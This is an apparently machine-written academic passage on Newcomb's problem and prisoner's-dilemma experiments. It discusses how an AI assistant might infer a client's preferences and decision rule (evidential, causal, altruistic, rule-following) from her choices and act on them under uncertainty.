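The binding test also separates the evidential reasoner from the other four, without involving anyone else's welfare. The figures assume prizes of $1 and $3 and a predictor that is 90% accurate. A liking for restriction could distort the prices people give, as could the confusion that led gym members to sign contracts both to exercise more and to exercise less. Repeating the offer after the prediction helps correct for this, provided people can also name a price for *accepting* binding. A causal reasoner would pay up to $1.40 to be bound before the prediction but would want at least $1 to be bound after it, a difference of $2.40. An evidential reasoner values the two offers equally. Someone who likes restriction values both offers more, which leaves the difference unchanged.

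Asking for beliefs works only if people state what they expect after each act, including the one they will not take. Researchers then need to check whether these answers predict people's choices, since a causal reasoner can believe in a correlation and ignore it. An evidential reasoner's choice depends on the difference between her two estimates, and a reciprocator's depends on how likely she thinks cooperation is. The test therefore separates each of these two from all the others, but it cannot separate the remaining three from one another.

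To identify people with an illusion of control, researchers could also ask what the other player would do if a coin toss had decided the participant's move. An evidential reasoner's projection gap should disappear, because a coin toss is no sign of what similar people will choose. Someone who thinks their move influences the other player's should still expect the two moves to match. Researchers should ask all of these questions before the choice, so that people don't adjust their answers to fit it. They can pay for accuracy only on the estimate for the move a person actually makes, because nobody can check the other estimate.

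### Removing the recipient

None of the five tests reliably separates the altruist from the rule-follower. One way to separate them is to keep a player's own payoffs the same but have nobody receive the partner's share. The altruist and the reciprocator then have no reason to cooperate. The rule-follower still does, because her formula counts only her own payoffs. The evidential reasoner does too, if her choice is still a sign of what the other player did.

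Cox and colleagues ran this test at Durham University. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got £5 each and two defectors got £1 each, while a lone defector got £7 and the cooperator got nothing. Of 44 students who played with one another, 12 (27%) cooperated. Another 49 played against choices earlier participants had already made, knowing that those participants would get nothing from the game. Of these, 11 (22%) cooperated.

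This suggests that many of the cooperators were not acting for a partner's benefit, but the groups were small. The results are compatible with any effect of removing the recipient between a drop in cooperation of about 22 percentage points and an increase of about 13, so altruism could still explain most of the cooperation. Cox and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference as small as theirs would take roughly 1,000 to 1,200 students in each group.

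### Fitting a mixture to Newcomb choices

Of the experiments described so far, only Naito and Shirado's includes a model that estimates how much causal and evidential reasoning contributed to choices in Newcomb's problem. They fitted it to Study 2, in which about 15% of people one-boxed with a random generator and about 44% with the AI.

Let D be how much more one-boxing is worth than two-boxing. With a sure prize S, a contingent prize L and a believed accuracy *p*, the two kinds of reasoning give

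causal: D<sub>c</sub> = −S

evidential: D<sub>e</sub> = (2*p* − 1)L − S

The model turns each difference into a choice probability with the Boltzmann formula, then mixes the probabilities:

P(one-box) = *f* · σ(βD<sub>e</sub>) + (1 − *f*) · σ(βD<sub>c</sub>)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). The sensitivity β is the same for everyone, and *p* is each participant's own estimate of accuracy. The evidential share *f* is the probability that a participant uses the evidential calculation, and it can differ between the AI and the random generator. Nozick's mixed reasoner combines the two *values* before choosing. In this model, each choice follows one calculation or the other.

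Naito and Shirado compared four models by leave-one-out scores, which measure how well a model predicts each participant after being fitted to all the others (lower is better).

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin | 830.4 |
| Causal only | 729.2 |
| Evidential only | 716.0 |
| Mixture | 713.0 |

The mixture scores best, but only slightly better than the evidential model. On another reported measure, which approximates the probability of the data under each model, the odds in favor of the mixture are less than two to one.

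The causal model was bound to do poorly because D<sub>c</sub> depends on neither the predictor nor anyone's beliefs, so the model gives every participant the same chance of one-boxing. Its score is the same as that of predicting a 29% chance for everyone. Its loss to a model whose predictions can differ between the AI and a random generator shows that the difference between those predictors matters, but the raw percentages had already shown this.

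A fairer comparison would be with a model that has no theory of reasoning and predicts 15% one-boxing with the random generator and 44% with the AI. Its score, calculated from the published rates, would be about 670, much better than the mixture's. The mixture does worse because it has to explain choices through each participant's stated belief, and one-boxers and two-boxers stated similar beliefs about the AI. The belief question may have measured people's real expectations badly. If it didn't, evidential reasoning of the kind in the formula cannot account for much of the effect.

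### What the estimated shares mean

The model's estimate of the evidential share is 0.68 with the AI (95% interval 0.43 to 0.93) and 0.44 with the random generator (0.08 to 0.84). Naito and Shirado estimate an 82.6% probability that the share is higher with the AI, and acknowledge that this is not decisive.

The figure for the random generator provides almost no information about *f*. Participants thought the generator would match their choice about half the time, and when *p* is one half, D<sub>e</sub> is also −S. Both kinds of reasoning then predict the same behavior, so *f* drops out of the formula. Only participants whose estimates were not close to 50% provide any information about *f*.

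The method still produces a number because it starts from an assumption about *f*. Before using any data, Naito and Shirado gave each share an average of 0.5 and a 95% chance of being between 0.09 and 0.91. The interval for the random generator is hardly narrower than that, so the estimate doesn't show that 44% of people reason evidentially about a random device.

Naito and Shirado report a β of 0.263 but do not state the unit of the payoffs. If the unit were dollars, the model would predict 43% one-boxing with the random generator, but the actual figure was 15.3%. It would also score roughly 780, worse than the causal model. They must have used some other unit, so using 0.263 with prizes in dollars will give the wrong probabilities. Matching the 15.3% requires a β of about 1.7 per dollar, as calculated earlier.

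Even if we knew the exact share of evidential reasoners, we would know little about any one person, because each participant in Study 2 chose only once. Suppose that 68% of people who face the AI reason evidentially, that they all believe it is 62% accurate, and that β is 1.7 per dollar. A one-boxer is then 84% likely to be an evidential reasoner, but a two-boxer is still 61% likely to be one. We also can't determine from the data whether 68% of people always reason evidentially or everyone does so 68% of the time. An assistant would need to know this, because learning how a client reasons is useful only if she will reason the same way next time.

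Observing several choices by the same person would help separate reasoning from preference, especially if both the sure prize and the predictor's record varied. With the contingent prize set at $3, an experimenter could find the largest sure prize that the person will leave behind.

| Predictor's accuracy | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner | Nozick's mixed reasoner, with an evidential weight of a third | Causal reasoner who enjoys one-boxing |
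|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0 | $0.60 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| 75% | $0 | $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 90% | $0 | $2.40 | $0.80 | $0.50 |

The last column is for someone who gets 50 cents' worth of pleasure from leaving money behind. At 75% accuracy her limit is the same as the mixed reasoner's, but it does not change with the predictor's record. An evidential reasoner who only partly believes the record could also look like the mixed reasoner, so the experimenter would still have to ask what she believes. The experimenter would also need the coin-toss question, because someone who thinks her choice may influence the box also gives up more when the predictor is more accurate.

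### Keeping several decision rules in play

A system that infers goals from everyday behavior can rarely run such experiments, so it will often have to act without knowing how someone reasons. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that algorithms use different principles to choose among sets of preferences that fit the same behavior. In a Newcomb-like dilemma, an algorithm may conclude that someone is selfish or generous with no evidence for either.

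The alternative is to keep a probability for every candidate. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as a way to carry out three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: an AI system's only objective should be to realize human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and human behavior should be its ultimate source of information about them. The system can use the probabilities to choose acts that do reasonably well across the candidates, or to gather more data where the uncertainty matters.

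To apply this to Newcomb-like dilemmas, the candidates should be pairs of preferences θ and decision rules *d*:

P(θ, *d* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | θ, *d*) · P(θ, *d*)

Suppose an assistant has seen a client pay up to $1.80 to give $3 in the two-player game. It considers her equally likely to be a selfish evidential reasoner or a causal altruist with a weight of 0.6. It must now choose a contract for her.

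| Contract | Worth to her if selfish | Worth to her if altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| $500 for her, $200 for the other side | 500 | 620 |
| $450 for her, $300 for the other side | 450 | 630 |
| $450 for her, $250 for the other side | 450 | 600 |

The first contract is better than the third under both explanations, so an assistant choosing between those two can sign the first without finding out which explanation is true. Whether the first is better than the second depends on which explanation is true. The first is worth $560 on average and the second $540. An assistant that knew her preferences would get her $500 or $630, an average of $565, so finding out is worth $5 to her. That may not justify interrupting her, but if the sums were a thousand times larger, finding out would be worth $5,000 and the assistant should ask.

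It should also choose a question that helps distinguish between the rival explanations. Watching her play the same game again would teach it nothing, because both explanations predict that she will pay. It would be much more useful to offer her the chance to spend $1 to give $3 to a stranger who has no choice to make. With a β of 3, an altruist accepts 92% of the time and a selfish person 5%. If she accepts, the chance that she is an altruist rises from 50% to 95%, and if she refuses, it falls to 8%. The choice should be real if possible, since a hypothetical gift costs her nothing.

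The assistant should not assume that a person follows one decision rule everywhere. Shah and colleagues had to assume that people plan in the same way in similar situations, and warned that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Someone might treat her vote as a sign of what others will do but think causally about medicine. The assistant should therefore give less weight to what it learned from one kind of decision when it interprets another.

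People may also change how they decide. Most earlier work on modeling people assumes their behavior follows a fixed pattern, according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning. In Naito and Shirado's Study 4, fewer people one-boxed after repeatedly finding Box B empty. An observer who assumed that people always choose the same way might conclude that the participants had come to value money more.

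Agreement between the candidate explanations is reassuring only if one of them is right. The list should include reciprocity, rule-following, belief in influence and misunderstanding, as well as causal and evidential reasoning. It can't include every conceivable explanation, because some would then always disagree. Shah and colleagues concluded from their experiments that systems need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in what researchers know about human biases. A short list of decision rules, with probabilities learned from people's choices, would be one compromise.

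### Whether evidential reasoning is a mistake

Suppose the assistant has established that a client is selfish and reasons evidentially. It now faces Newcomb's problem on her behalf. A predictor that is 90% accurate has already either put $3 in one box or left it empty, and a second box holds a sure dollar. She would take only the first box. Should the assistant do the same, or take both boxes because she wants money?

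The argument for taking both boxes is that the chooser gets a dollar more, whatever is in the other box. Many one-boxers might agree if they thought about it longer. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* suggests that people use a tacit rule of thumb of treating very strongly correlated things as causally connected. They need not believe in the connection or notice that they are acting on it. If this explains why one-boxing was so much more common in the paper's first experiment than in its second, many one-boxers misjudged how the money gets into the box, and an assistant that corrected for the mistake would give them what they wanted.

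The same paper reports an argument by the philosopher Dilip Ninan that supports the same conclusion. People who feel drawn to one-boxing tend not to feel drawn to the matching choice in medical cases, such as giving up a harmless pleasure because it is a symptom of disease. Since the cases have the same structure, Ninan doubts that one-boxing attracts people for evidential reasons. The cold-water experiment complicates his argument, because its participants did seem to produce a favorable symptom. But most of them denied doing so, and people don't usually deny acting on a principle they endorse.

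Some people understand that their choice can't affect the box and still one-box. Naito and Shirado decline to call one-boxing irrational in itself, because it can maximize expected utility under evidential reasoning. *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* gives the classic exchange, in which a one-boxer asks a two-boxer why she isn't rich if she is so rational. The two-boxer answers that the predictor rewards people with irrational dispositions, and that it is too late for her to do anything about that.

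More evidence about the boxes would not end this argument, because both sides can accept that one-boxers do better on average and that each one-boxer would have had a dollar more by taking both boxes. They disagree about which comparison should guide a choice. Surveying people's choices wouldn't help much either. *how to not do decision theory backwards* argues against treating intuitions about particular cases as direct support for a decision theory. If that is right, the popularity of one-boxing in an experiment is not a reason to think it correct or incorrect.

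Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result on inferring preferences to David Hume's point that facts about what is do not establish what ought to be. They suggest using people's shared judgments about one another's irrationality to decide which parts of a person's behavior are mistakes. That would work for the student who underestimates how long a paper will take, since nearly everyone, including the student, would call it an error. But there is no such consensus about one-boxing, even among specialists.

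A client may also be unsure which decision theory is right. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* notes that with the standard prizes, even modest confidence in a theory that favors one-boxing could justify one-boxing. With prizes of $1 and $3 and a predictor that is 90% accurate, she would need to be about 42% confident. An unsure person might therefore leave $1,000 behind in one problem and take the extra dollar in another. She would be hedging consistently, but an observer who allowed only for pure causal and pure evidential reasoners would have trouble explaining both choices.

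The assistant could explain both arguments to her and see what she chooses. Some psychologists have proposed a similar test, in which a principle of reasoning gains support if people accept it more readily the better they understand it. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, doubts that this test can decide between rival theories of rationality and sees little evidence that anyone has applied it successfully. An explanation can also steer people's choices by emphasizing some outcomes over others.

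But the assistant only needs to know whether the client stands by her way of choosing, not which theory is true. If she says she had thought her choice would change what was in the box, she made a mistake and would presumably want it corrected. If she says she knows it can't and would still leave the dollar, the assistant has no misunderstanding to correct, and taking both boxes would mean overruling her. Naito and Shirado asked their participants which choice was more rational, with "not sure" as one of the answers. Such a question takes a few seconds and would help separate people who endorse one-boxing from people who choose it without much thought.

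The dispute matters less if the predictor has not yet forecast the assistant's choice, because the assistant can then commit to one-boxing for either kind of client. If the predictor has already made its forecast and the assistant cannot contact the client, it has to weigh a certain loss of $1 from one-boxing on the causal view against an expected gain of $1.40 on the evidential view.
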